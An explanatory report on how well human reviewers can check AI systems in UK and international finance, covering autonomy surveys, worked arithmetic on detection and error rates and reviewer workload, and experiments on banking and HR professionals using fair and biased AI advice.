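Many reviewers check the output of a system their employer bought. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems in the 2026 survey. Among systems that firms rated as highly material, the share was 53%, up from 35% two years earlier.

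While 77% of firms reported deep knowledge of the systems they had built in-house, only 24% did for vendor systems. 凤凰网 adds that 81% relied mainly on the supplier's safety assurances. Even if a product has passed its supplier's tests, a bank can't tell from that how often it will be wrong about the bank's own customers.

Understanding the software matters more for some parts of a review than for others. The loan officer can compare the electrician's stated income with his tax return without knowing anything about the software, but it is harder for her to decide when to distrust his 4% default score. If a vendor fitted the scoring model mostly to salaried employees, it may be unreliable for people whose income varies from month to month. The officer would then have good reason to look more closely at self-employed applicants, but she wouldn't know to do so unless somebody told her about the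 gap in the data.

Updates cause a related problem. An officer who has worked with a tool for a year learns which errors it tends to make, such as missing debts to private lenders. If the vendor then changes the model, she may keep checking for an error it no longer makes and overlook a new one.

The 77% doesn't mean that reviewers understand in-house systems well either, because the knowledge may belong to data scientists whom the loan officer has never met. But she can at least ask them why a score looks odd, whereas with a vendor's system the bank may have no one who can answer.

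### Two different 2% figures

In a 2024 Bank of England and FCA survey of 118 firms, 2% of AI use cases involved fully autonomous decisions. The 2026 figure is also 2%, but it is a share of firms rather than use cases, so the two figures don't show whether autonomy changed over those two years.

The share of AI use cases that are fully autonomous can differ from the share of firms that have one. Suppose 100 firms each have ten use cases, and 20 of the 1,000 (2%) are fully autonomous. If those 20 belong to 20 different firms, 20% of firms have an autonomous system, but if they all belong to two firms, only 2% do. In practice, large banks dominate a count of use cases. The median number of use cases in 2024 was nine among all respondents and 49 among large international banks.

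The surveys also counted different technologies. The 2024 figure covered every kind of AI, while the 2026 figure covers only agents. In the 2024 survey, the most common kind was gradient boosting, a statistical method that lenders often use for scoring. Language models and other large general-purpose models made up only 17% of use cases.

The earlier survey is still useful as a description of 2024. Firms reported some degree of automated decision-making in 55% of use cases. About a quarter of those were semi-autonomous, meaning the system could make a range of decisions but people oversaw the critical or ambiguous ones. Firms rated 62% of their use cases as low in materiality and 16% as high. Forty-six percent of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, mostly because outside suppliers had built some of it.

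### Why another survey found autonomy at 93%

In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation that promotes secure cloud computing and AI, announced in a press release, *Financial Services Industry Shifts from AI Adoption to Governance* (2026), that 93% of financial organisations using AI agents had granted them "some form of autonomy". Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, kept the qualification, but CIO Dive wrote that 93% of the firms were giving their agents autonomy. The 93% figure appears to contradict the British figure of 2%.

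The Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of Cloud and AI for Financial Services 2026* divides organisations that use AI agents into four groups. In 7%, the agents have no autonomy and people make all the decisions. In 55%, agents have limited autonomy and perform tasks under active human oversight, which the alliance calls the "human in the loop" model. In 33%, agents act independently in low-risk situations within set guardrails, and in 5% they act independently even for critical actions.

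The 93% is the sum of the last three groups, so well over half of the organisations in it keep a human in the loop. A bank whose officers supervise an AI that drafts loan recommendations could belong to both the alliance's 93% and the British 80% that use agents for decision support.

The two surveys' percentages are also based on different totals. The British figures are shares of all firms that completed the long questionnaire, while the alliance's are shares of the 62% of respondents whose organisations use agents. Multiplying the alliance's figures by 0.62 makes them roughly comparable.

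| Share of all respondents | Bank of England and FCA | Cloud Security Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI agents | 80% | 62% |
| Conditional autonomy | 22% | about 20% |
| Broad or high autonomy | 2% | about 3% |

The match in the lower rows is partly coincidence. British firms could report several levels, but the alliance's respondents apparently each chose one, since the four groups add up to 100%. The surveys also define the levels differently, so an agent that pays small invoices within fixed limits might count as constrained execution in the British survey and as conditional autonomy in the alliance's. But neither survey suggests that many firms let agents take important actions alone.

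Some of the difference remains after these adjustments. Depending on how far the groups overlap, between 58% and 88% of British firms with agents had at least one that went beyond decision support, which is still below 93%. The alliance's "limited autonomy" probably includes tools that the British regulators would classify as decision support, because drafting a recommendation is also performing a task.

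The alliance defined agents broadly enough to include simple bots. This probably helps to explain why about 39% of its respondents (63% of those with agents) used them for customer service, while only 16% of British firms had agents for automated customer communications. About 12% of the alliance's respondents used agents in trading and investment management, but that category is also broad enough to include ordinary algorithmic trading.

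The alliance found fewer organisations with agents than the British regulators did, although its broad definition should have raised the number. One likely reason is that it ran its survey from January to March 2026, several months before the British one. Another is that its 340 responses came from individual professionals, many of them in security or IT. Some worked for cloud providers or regulators, and 11% of respondents did not know whether their organisation used agents. The alliance recruited them through its own network, partner organisations and events.

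Anjuna, which sells software for controlling AI agents, commissioned the survey and benefits if banks worry about autonomy. The alliance nevertheless published the full breakdown and warned readers to treat the results as indications of direction rather than precise measurements. The data don't support the alliance's description of the 5% with high autonomy as important compared with three years earlier. The questions about AI were new in 2026, so the alliance had no earlier figure, and 5% of agent users is at most about eleven people.

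The alliance's finding that 85% of respondents expect agents to make payments is also compatible with the British figure of at most 9%. The 85% is about agents that consumers will use to buy things at some point, and the British figure is for firms' own agents within a year.

### What the Cambridge survey adds

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 52% of financial firms were adopting agentic AI. 29% of firms were piloting it, which leaves 23% using it more widely. The centre surveyed 352 financial firms around the world between October 2025 and January 2026. It defined agentic AI as systems that pursue a goal by carrying out a series of steps autonomously, choosing tools and revising their approach as they go.

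Adoption in this sense shows how widely a firm uses agents but gives little information about whether anyone approves their actions. A lender that lets ten employees test an agent counts towards the 52%, even if the agent can't change any records. The Cambridge figure is therefore consistent with the British finding that 2% of firms have broadly autonomous agents.

The Cambridge figure is further from the British finding that 80% of firms have deployed agents. Differences between the samples probably explain only a little of this gap, although the Cambridge sample included many small firms and over half its firms were in emerging or developing economies. Adoption was 57% among firms with at least 50 employees and 47% among smaller ones. It was 57% among fintechs (newer technology-based firms) and 45% among traditional institutions. Reweighting the sample by either characteristic would therefore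 leave the overall figure between 45% and 57%. The British survey's later date and its inclusion of decision-support tools more likely explain the gap.

The centre also asked companies that sell AI to financial firms about the most autonomous product they offered. Of the 143 that answered, 21% said the AI only made recommendations, and 29% said it acted after a human approved. Another 26% said a person could intervene while the AI acted, and 24% said it was fully autonomous. These figures are shares of vendors, not of sales. The centre says more autonomy may be acceptable for some tasks, such as narrow, repetitive ones like sorting alerts.

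If a quarter of vendors already sell fully autonomous products, a lack of suitable software is unlikely to be the main reason so few British firms use broadly autonomous agents. Firms are at least partly choosing to be cautious, perhaps with regulators' encouragement. A firm could change its mind faster than it could build the monitoring it would then need.

Many firms seem worried about automating too much. Among the Cambridge survey's financial firms, 55% named the loss of human oversight and "collective forgetting" as a major risk, compared with 42% of the regulators who answered. The centre uses these terms for organisations losing the ability to do a task by hand once they have automated it. This could also make human review worse, because a loan officer who hasn't read a bank statement in three years may not know what to look for in one. The survey did not measure whether organisations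 have actually lost this ability.

### What a questionnaire can't count

None of these surveys measured how many errors reviewers catch. A bank whose officers open the tax returns and one whose officers approve the summaries without checking them would both truthfully report using human sign-off.

The accuracy figures that firms collect also don't measure what human reviewers contribute. In 2024, 88% of British firms using AI monitored measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. For a model that predicts loan defaults, recall is the share of defaulting borrowers whom the model had flagged. A bank can calculate this without knowing what the loan officer did. To measure her contribution, it would also have to record where she departed from the model and whether she was right.

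Survey respondents may not know about the errors either. When the Cloud Security Alliance asked about AI security incidents, 20% of those who answered reported one and another 21% were unsure. Nearly a third of all respondents skipped the question. A wrongly approved loan is usually harder to notice than a security breach, and a compliance manager is even less likely to hear about it.

A count of firms also gives a small broker the same weight as a national bank. If one of the two British firms with broadly autonomous agents were a large bank, its agents could affect more customers than the agents of the next fifty firms combined. The regulators could correct for this by asking firms how many decisions each system makes and what share a person reviews.

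Firms would find it harder to report a detection rate, even if they all wanted to. A bank can eventually find out whether the borrowers it accepted repaid their loans, but not whether the applicants it refused would have done so. It therefore can't tell from its repayment records whether the officer was right to approve those refusals.

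## Why low autonomy makes review feasible: the arithmetic

Banks lack data on error and detection rates, so this section uses invented figures to show when review helps, when it does harm, and how quickly the review work grows once a system can act on its own.

### What a reviewer needs

The loan officer can check the electrician's file largely because the bank's AI can only make a recommendation. It makes one per applicant, so her workload depends on how many people apply for loans. The recommendation waits in a queue, and the electrician loses little if the officer reads it a few hours later. It fits on one screen, next to the documents it is based on. If it is wrong, she can discard it before any money moves.

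All four conditions weaken when the system gains the power to act. An agent makes decisions of its own, such as requesting a missing bank statement, updating a customer record, ordering a credit report and booking a payment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents acting faster than people can review them. Repeated requests for approval wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex. The firm may not notice, because this can go on for a long time before anything fails.

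Some actions leave little time for review because they are only useful if they are fast. For example, a bank has to decide whether to block a card payment while the customer is standing at the till. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about AI in software development, proposes a rule that carries over to finance. If a competent reviewer needs more time than is available, the action shouldn't go into an approval queue. The firm should either set limits within which the system may act alone or not let it take the action.

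A chain of actions is also harder to inspect than half a page of text. Suppose an agent mistakes the electrician's turnover for his income at its third step, uses the figure to choose a loan product at the seventh, and writes to him with an offer at the twelfth. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls it contamination when an agent keeps and reuses a wrong result like this, and a cascade when one error influences several later events. An officer who reads only the letter sees that it is well written, but not that the offer is based on the wrong income.

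Finally, the bank may be able to reverse an action but not its consequences. If an agent takes a payment from the wrong customer's account, the bank can refund it the next day. But if her rent payment bounced in the meantime, she will still have been late paying her landlord.

### The error rate after review

Let e be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, d the detection rate, and f the share of right outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. She misses 1 − d of the wrong outputs, which leaves e(1 − d). She also spoils f of the right ones, which adds (1 − e)f. The error rate after review is therefore:

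e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The formula assumes that the reviewer corrects every error she catches. Review lowers the error rate only if she removes more errors than she adds, that is, if e·d > (1 − e)·f.

Suppose a bank's AI drafts 1,000 credit memos a day. The officers who check them catch 70% of the wrong memos and introduce errors into 0.5% of the correct ones. The table compares an AI that gets 4% of memos wrong with one that gets 0.5% wrong.

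| Memos per day | AI wrong 4% of the time | AI wrong 0.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 40 | 5 |
| Wrong and missed by the officers | 12 | 1.5 |
| Right but spoiled by the officers | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Wrong after review | 16.8 | 6.5 |

With the weaker AI, review removes more than half of the wrong memos. But when the same officers review the better AI's memos just as carefully, the bank ends up with more wrong memos than the AI produced. As the AI improves, the officers have fewer wrong memos to catch but about as many right ones to spoil. They spoil as many memos as they correct when the AI is wrong about 0.71% of the time.

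Errors rarely cost the same amount, so counting memos is not enough to judge review. With the better AI, the officers fix 3.5 memos a day and spoil about 5. The bank still gains if the errors they catch are mostly loans that would have defaulted and the errors they introduce are mostly requests for a slightly smaller loan than necessary. Review reduces the bank's losses as long as the average false correction costs less than about 70% of what the average caught error would have cost.

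People can do much more damage than these officers. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants tried to detect deception with the help of a model that was right 90% of the time, but they were right only 76% of the time. They must have reversed at least about 16% of the model's right answers, and more if they corrected any of its errors. But people are poor at detecting lies, and an officer comparing an income figure with a tax return has a much easier task.

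### Six minutes or nineteen seconds

If each memo takes six minutes to check, 1,000 memos take 100 hours, and the bank needs 15 officers who each review for seven hours to finish them in a day. Six minutes is realistic for a focused check. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) cites a US state whose experienced caseworkers took under five minutes to check the income in an application for food assistance. A broader check took about seven and a half minutes.

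Now suppose the bank replaces the memo-writing system with an agent that takes 20 actions per case, and someone has to approve each one. The same 15 officers would have 20,000 actions to approve and about 19 seconds for each. To spend six minutes on every action, the bank would need 286 officers.

How much an officer can catch in 19 seconds depends on how long errors take to find. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search. If an error is present and takes an average of k minutes to find, the chance of finding it within t minutes is 1 − exp(−t/k). If k is five minutes, as in Lijo's example, an officer finds 70% of errors in six minutes and 6% in 19 seconds.

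The second figure is too pessimistic for most actions, because an action should be easier to check than a whole memo. If checking an action took a twentieth of the work, 19 seconds would again be enough to catch about 70%. But the officer also has to work out which customer the action concerns and what the agent did before it. If that takes ten of her 19 seconds, her detection rate falls to about 45%.

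Lijo also works out when checking stops being worth the time. In the example, a missed error takes ten hours to sort out, while one caught in review takes ten minutes to fix. If a draft contains an error, the first minute of checking has about a one-in-five chance of finding it and saving 590 minutes. That minute saves more time than it takes only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. If a missed error took a hundred hours to sort out, the threshold would be about 0.08%, so a bank should keep checking large loans long after it has stopped checking small ones.

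This gives the bank a second reason to stop reviewing a very accurate system, besides the errors that reviewers add. But the bank would first have to show that the system is that accurate. Lijo calculates that the bank would need to audit 352 drafts in a row without finding a mistake to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 0.85%.

When the AI's error rate is above the threshold, a worker who knows that rate and minimises total cost misses errors in about 0.85% of drafts, whatever the rate, because she spends less time checking a better AI's work. She would check a draft for nearly eight minutes if the AI were wrong 4% of the time and for just over four if it were wrong 2% of the time. A better AI saves her time, but customers see no improvement until it is good enough to need no checking. The exact result depends on Lijo's formula for the search, and no one has shown that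 loan officers behave this way.

Longer chains of actions also contain more errors. If each step has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that all 20 steps in a case go right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so about 18% of cases contain at least one error. With ten steps, just under 10% do. Real errors are not independent. If most of them come from a few confusing files, fewer cases will contain an error, but those cases may contain several.

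Developers seem to keep the chains short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields, in which 68% of the systems ran for at most ten steps before intervention.

### Why rare errors are harder to notice

The table uses the same 70% detection rate for both AI systems, but people usually catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists study this with search tasks, such as finding a weapon in images of luggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the best-known result, in which Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1% and the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

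*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, but rarity had no reliable effect on how well they could tell targets from non-targets. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners showed no reliable advantage over novices.

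People who want more evidence miss more targets, but they usually also raise fewer false alarms. At the bank, d and f would therefore both fall as the AI improves. If, with the better AI, the officers caught only 40% of the wrong memos but spoiled only 0.1% of the right ones, they would reduce five wrong memos to about four. Review would no longer do harm, but the bank would pay for 100 hours of work a day to avoid one wrong memo. With the weaker AI in the table, 100 hours avoided 23.

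The laboratory results may exaggerate the problem for lenders. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when participants learned after each trial whether they had been right, feedback that loan officers seldom get. The smaller studies also tended to report the largest effects, which can be a sign that weaker results went unpublished. Searching an image also only partly resembles reading a credit file, where the officer knows which figures to compare.

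Boredom may explain much of the effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had people look for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses of the 60 people they kept, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in misses between the two groups. If loan officers are similar, telling them to be more suspicious may help less than giving them shorter shifts or more varied work.

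Trust in automation adds to the problem. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, earlier research found that people monitoring automated systems noticed more failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

Lijo's model suggests why a firm might not mind at first if workers trust an AI too much. If the AI is wrong more than about 8.5% of the time and a worker believes it is ten times more accurate than it is, she saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft, but the firm loses 33.5 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the extra errors. If she underestimates its accuracy by the same factor, the firm loses only about seven minutes. Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer that checked briefs against company filings. When Lijo told it that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they did, it checked seven fewer of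 the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. The experiment involved no human reviewers.

The errors that remain in a better system may also be harder to see, however alert the reviewer is. Banks often use face recognition to confirm a new customer's identity. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested 801 people on pairs of different faces that commercial software had scored as similar. The software would have wrongly matched some pairs only at a lenient setting, and others even at a strict one. People mistook 8.5% of the first group for the same person, and 21% of the second. Everyone saw equal numbers of each, so rarity can't explain the difference. The strict setting had removed the easy errors and left pairs who looked very alike.

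Edakoth and colleagues' strict setting cut the software's false matches about a hundredfold, which far outweighs the rise in the share that people missed, so a less accurate system would not be safer. Participants were worse at recognizing true matches, failing to confirm a third of the pairs that showed the same person. The researchers had chosen difficult pairs and shown three times as many mismatches as matches, which may have encouraged people to answer "different". Still, if bank staff rejected genuine customers at anything like that rate, these false corrections would far outnumber the frauds they caught.

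### What a second reviewer adds

A bank worried about missed errors might ask two officers to check each memo separately, and change it if either objects. If each catches 70% of the errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss 9%. With the weaker AI, missed errors fall from 12 a day to 3.6. The officers' false corrections double to 9.6, so the bank ends up with about 13 wrong memos a day instead of 17.

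But officers tend to miss the same things. Suppose ten of the 40 wrong memos omit a debt that appears in none of the documents, and an officer catches 28 of the other 30. Her detection rate is still 70%. A second officer with the same documents will catch the two errors she missed among those 30, but none of the ten. Missed errors fall only from 12 to 10, false corrections still double, and the bank is left with almost 20 wrong memos a day, more than it had with one officer.

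The experimental evidence on pairs is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce misses of rare targets. One was to have two people search together, which didn't help. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases among the scans did not improve sensitivity over double screening. Working together may matter, since two people who share a screen can share their assumptions. A bank would gain more from a second officer who looked at different evidence, for example by phoning the electrician to ask about his debts.

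By the same reasoning, the detection rate depends on how well the officer does on the cases the AI gets wrong, which may be much worse than her overall performance. Some products' errors are easier to spot than others'. At the strict setting in Edakoth and colleagues' study, the share of false matches that people missed varied nearly twofold across four programs of comparable accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a similar comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability. A bank that chooses a product on accuracy alone could have to review a third more work than necessary.

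### When a caught error stays wrong

The example so far assumes that officers correctly fix every error they catch. In practice, an officer may notice that the electrician's income is wrong and replace it with another wrong figure. If officers fix only 80% of the errors they catch, the bank ends up with about 22 wrong memos a day from the weaker AI instead of 17.

Chohlas-Wood built imperfect correction into a simulation of the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income American households buy food. From October 2027, states whose payment error rate, measured in dollars, reaches 6% will have to cover part of the cost of benefits. To reduce errors, states can have experienced staff check a case after a caseworker has decided it and before the state pays. The simulation compares using a statistical model to pick out risky cases for these checks with using a language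 model to flag specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. The AI looks for people's mistakes here, the reverse of the loan example, but in both cases a person decides what to correct before any money moves.

Chohlas-Wood assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors that leave a trace in the file, and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags. Together, the two steps fix 64% of the errors that leave a trace. An ordinary check, in which the reviewer searches one part of the file without a flag, succeeds half the time. The AI does not flag errors that leave no trace, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned.

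Among the 26 states and the District of Columbia that started at or above 6%, AI flags alone brought 19 below the threshold, risk scores alone brought 25, and the combination brought 26. Where both risk scores alone and the combination succeeded, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much review time. When Chohlas-Wood lowered the reviewers' success with flagged errors from 80% to 60%, the combination succeeded in 24 places. When the AI's flagging rate fell by the same amount instead, the combination succeeded in 25. The reviewers' failures had a slightly larger effect because, in this design, nobody searched a flagged case again, whereas a case the AI missed could still get an ordinary check. A bank that lets officers close a file once they have dealt with its alerts has the same weakness.

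These results are estimates of what could happen if the assumptions hold. Chohlas-Wood used real payment records, but no AI read any case files, and the 80% figures are guesses. The simulated reviewers also never turn a correct payment into a wrong one, though real reviewers would have many chances to, since one flag in five is assumed to be false.

### Whether approving every action can last

Officials and firms increasingly doubt that people can keep approving AI actions one by one. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a European Central Bank forum in June that having a person approve everything an agent does is "unlikely to be realistic" (*Agents of change*, 2026). She added that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind, and that firms may need more sophisticated governance. Phoebe Seers of Reuters described the speech as a potential shift,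 since the Bank had insisted for years that its existing frameworks were sufficient.

Breeden also co-chairs the Bank of England's AI Consortium, whose members come from banks, technology firms and universities. The February *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a concern that human-in-the-loop review may become strained as firms adopt agents and move them from the back office into markets. Members also said agents might shorten decision times so much that kill switches and other interventions would be hard to use. One member thought errors could become so hard to detect that firms might have to monitor a system's individual components in real time, rather than its outputs.

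By June, members were discussing alternatives, according to the Bank of England's minutes of the next meeting. One was wargaming, in which a firm simulates failures to see how its systems respond. They also discussed "execution boundaries", which separate a language model's reasoning from the fixed software that carries out actions. At the Bank's earlier roundtables with banks and insurers, several participants said that traditional model validation wouldn't be sustainable either as agents spread.

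These are opinions, and nobody at the meetings seems to have offered figures for the cost of review. The invented bank shows why the opinions are plausible. If an officer costs £50,000 a year, the 15 who check memos cost £750,000, and the 286 needed to spend six minutes on each agent action would cost £14.3 million. The bank can also double the number of agents by paying for more computing, but it has to hire officers one at a time.

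Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, argues that even a bank that could afford review will probably cut it. *AI and financial stability* (Danielsson, 2025) lists "We will always have a human in the loop" among promises that are usually not credible. Managers come to trust AI because it does simple tasks well, so they give it harder ones, until the firm depends on it whatever its senior people once intended. Danielsson expects this to continue as long as AI delivers significant savings. In the example, the manager of a bank with the better AI would spend £750,000 a year to avoid about one wrong memo a day, and would find it hard to defend that budget if a rival had cut its own review.

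Firms decide how much autonomy their AI systems have, and most have so far kept it low. Very few British firms reported broadly autonomous agents, even though vendors already sell them. Roundtable participants said that caution in firms' risk departments may be delaying AI projects, but they disagreed about whether it was excessive. Breeden noted that shoppers still mostly use agents for recommendations and complete the purchase themselves, and that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. She also warned that this could change quickly in trading.

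Breeden objects to having a person approve *all* agent actions, but a bank doesn't have to do that. Most of the agent's 20 actions might be reading documents and drafting text. If the bank requires approval only for the action that commits it to a loan, the officers are back to 1,000 decisions a day. They would face more errors, however. If any of the 20 steps can spoil the memo, 18% of memos will arrive wrong, and officers who catch 70% of those will miss about 54 a day. The officers can handle this workload, but the bank needs a more reliable agent or some automatic checks along the way.

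Finance has also kept some expensive human checks for a long time. Banks still have a second clerk release large payments because a single fraud can cost more than years of the clerk's salary. They stopped having people approve ordinary card payments long ago, since customers wouldn't wait and most errors were small. Danielsson's prediction seems most likely to come true for work like card payments, where volumes are high and mistakes cost little. A mistake on a small consumer loan also costs the bank little, though it may seriously affect a wrongly refused borrower.

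Narrow permissions may not be enough to keep an AI's role advisory. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, write that limiting AI to advisory roles "will not be sustainable". They are discussing financial authorities, but the reasoning also applies to banks. Once an institution relies on AI for its analysis, it may have no alternative to accepting the AI's advice, which makes the AI the decision-maker even though it has no power to act.

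This could happen at the electrician's bank without anyone changing the software's permissions. Danielsson notes that automation can hollow out junior roles and weaken a firm's capacity for oversight over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly notes that software developers find even simple faults hard to fix once they lose familiarity with the code they review. A bank that wants its officers' approval to remain a real check has to keep paying some of them to read bank statements and assess applicants themselves.

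## Controlled experiments on people who review AI recommendations

A bank can't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, but experimenters can avoid this problem. They can record how every applicant behaves before anyone chooses between them, or use old loans whose outcomes they already know. They can also decide who sees an AI's advice and whether that advice is biased. In the lending experiments described here, people who saw an algorithm's advice did worse on average than the algorithm alone, and they were poor at telling good advice from bad.

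### Two AIs and 1,411 professionals

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran an experiment to find out whether human oversight stops a discriminatory AI from causing discriminatory decisions. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes how 705 banking professionals and 706 human resources professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants, some with an AI's help and some without.

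In February 2023, the researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in the two countries as applicants and gave each of them two tasks. In the lending task, each applicant decided how much to return if a banker lent them 100 points that grew to 300. They could return from 0 to 300 points, and returned 108 on average. In the hiring task, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes and got 61 right on average. All the applicants did both tasks before any professional saw their details, so the researchers knew how much each one would repay, including those nobody chose.

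The researchers then trained two models for each task. The "generic" AI predicted performance from age, education, income, gender, nationality and an interview score from a short questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI did not use gender or nationality, so it never gave anyone a better grade for being a man or a German. This doesn't guarantee fair results, since income, for example, can partly stand in for gender. Removing the two inputs also reduced the lending model's accuracy from 92% to 85%.

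That summer, each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. Most pairs differed in gender or nationality. 460 professionals saw only the applicants' characteristics, 474 also saw the fair AI's grades, and 477 also saw the generic AI's grades. The AI graded each characteristic and each applicant overall, on a scale from double minus to double plus. The researchers told people which AI they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Each professional's bonus depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

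Before professionals chose between applicants, the researchers asked them how important each characteristic was and which type of applicant they preferred. Only 17% said gender was irrelevant, and only 10% said nationality was. But people may not know or admit their own biases, so the researchers relied mainly on the choices themselves. They used a statistical model to estimate how much being a woman, or an Italian, changed an applicant's chance of selection when age, education, income and interview score were equal. If professionals picked the woman over an otherwise equal man in 54% of pairs, for instance, they would have a bias of four percentage points in women's favour, which no single choice could reveal.

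### Equal reliance on fair and biased advice

The professionals made little use of either AI. Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one, contrary to what the researchers had predicted before the experiment.

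The next table shows how much this reduced repayments by comparing the average number of points repaid by the applicants the bankers chose with the average for those the AI recommended.

| Points repaid per loan of 100 | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants the bankers chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Applicants the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

Bankers without an AI did about as well as chance, and having one didn't help them. The same was true of the human resources professionals. The AIs' advantage is probably exaggerated, because the researchers trained the models on the same 528 people whom the professionals then judged, and the recommendations would have been less accurate for new applicants. Even so, most people in the experiment didn't follow the recommendations, though they would have done better if they had.

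The advice still affected who got chosen. Without an AI, the professionals as a group slightly favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but German professionals continued to favour Germans. It isn't obvious why grades that didn't depend on gender or nationality would reduce one bias but not the other.

The generic AI made professionals less likely to choose Italians. Italian professionals showed no bias against their compatriots when they worked alone, but they too favoured Germans once they saw the AI's grades. The study's two published accounts differ on how the AI affected choices between men and women. The conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues), reports that the preference for women turned into discrimination against them. The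 detailed analysis in the longer report describes only a weaker preference for women overall, with a reversal among male professionals. In both accounts, the AI moved choices towards men.

These shifts are compatible with the low compliance rate. A professional who mostly ignores the grades may still follow them when two applicants seem equal. If the AI favors German applicants in every such case, a small influence on each choice adds up to a bias across thousands of choices.

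The researchers also tested a worry raised by the economist T. A. Khan, that accurate advice from a fair AI could let a biased person discriminate more precisely. Suppose a manager prefers men and will hire a woman only if she is at least two points better. The woman's true quality is 7 and the man's is 6. If an AI reports this accurately, the manager hires the man. Without the AI, the manager has to guess, and might hire the woman after rating her 8 and him 5. The researchers found no sign of this effect, since people's stated preferences affected their choices about as much with an AI as without one. But the test was weak, because participants hardly used the AI's advice, so it could do little to make their discrimination more precise.

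### What the bankers did and said

Without an AI, the bankers making lending decisions showed no measurable bias by gender, nationality or age, and they gave more weight to income than the human resources professionals did. The preference for women that the fair AI removed therefore seems to have come mainly from hiring. The published estimates of how each AI changed bias combine the two groups, so they don't show that a fair AI made lending fairer.

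Bankers reported relying on the AI less than human resources professionals did, understanding it less well, and finding it less fair and less accurate. These answers are a poor guide to behaviour, because people who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. Users of the fair AI also rated it no fairer than users of the generic AI rated theirs, even though the researchers had told everyone which kind they had. A bank that surveys its officers about how they use a tool could be misled in the same way.

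The researchers later interviewed 13 of the professionals. The interviewees generally welcomed AI for processing data but were warier of letting it guide decisions, and they doubted it could judge an interview. They believed they were better than AI at weighing an applicant's circumstances as a whole. One German banker said staff could depart from an AI's suggestion if they had spoken to the customer and could justify their view.

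Many interviewees also assumed that the AI only added up an applicant's characteristics, whereas people considered how these affected one another. The model could take account of combinations, such as a low income at a young age, but the software that explained its predictions showed each characteristic as a separate plus or minus. This display was meant to help reviewers judge the AI, but it encouraged this mistake and gave them a reason to underrate the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues cite other research suggesting that people are the ones who tend to reason additively.

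When fairness conflicted with their employer's policy, the interviewees tended to put the employer first. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one banker said. Interviews with thirteen volunteers can't establish how common this view is, but it is a problem for any rule that relies on reviewers to stop discrimination, because an officer with the ability and authority to reject a biased recommendation may still believe her job is to follow it. Interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

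### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. The results show some of both, since the professionals rejected good recommendations but the generic AI also biased them against Italians.

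The acceptance rate alone can't distinguish these failures. Suppose an AI makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, ten of which are wrong. One officer rejects exactly those ten, while another rejects ten correct recommendations and accepts all the wrong ones. Both accept 90% of the recommendations, but the first makes no wrong decisions and the second makes 20.

In the notation used earlier, where e is the AI's error rate, d the detection rate and f the share of right outputs that the reviewer spoils, the acceptance rate is:

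(1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − d)

Even if the bank knows e, the share of AI recommendations that are wrong, it can't tell from the overall acceptance rate how carefully its staff review them. Different acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations can produce the same overall rate, so the bank needs to count acceptances separately for each.

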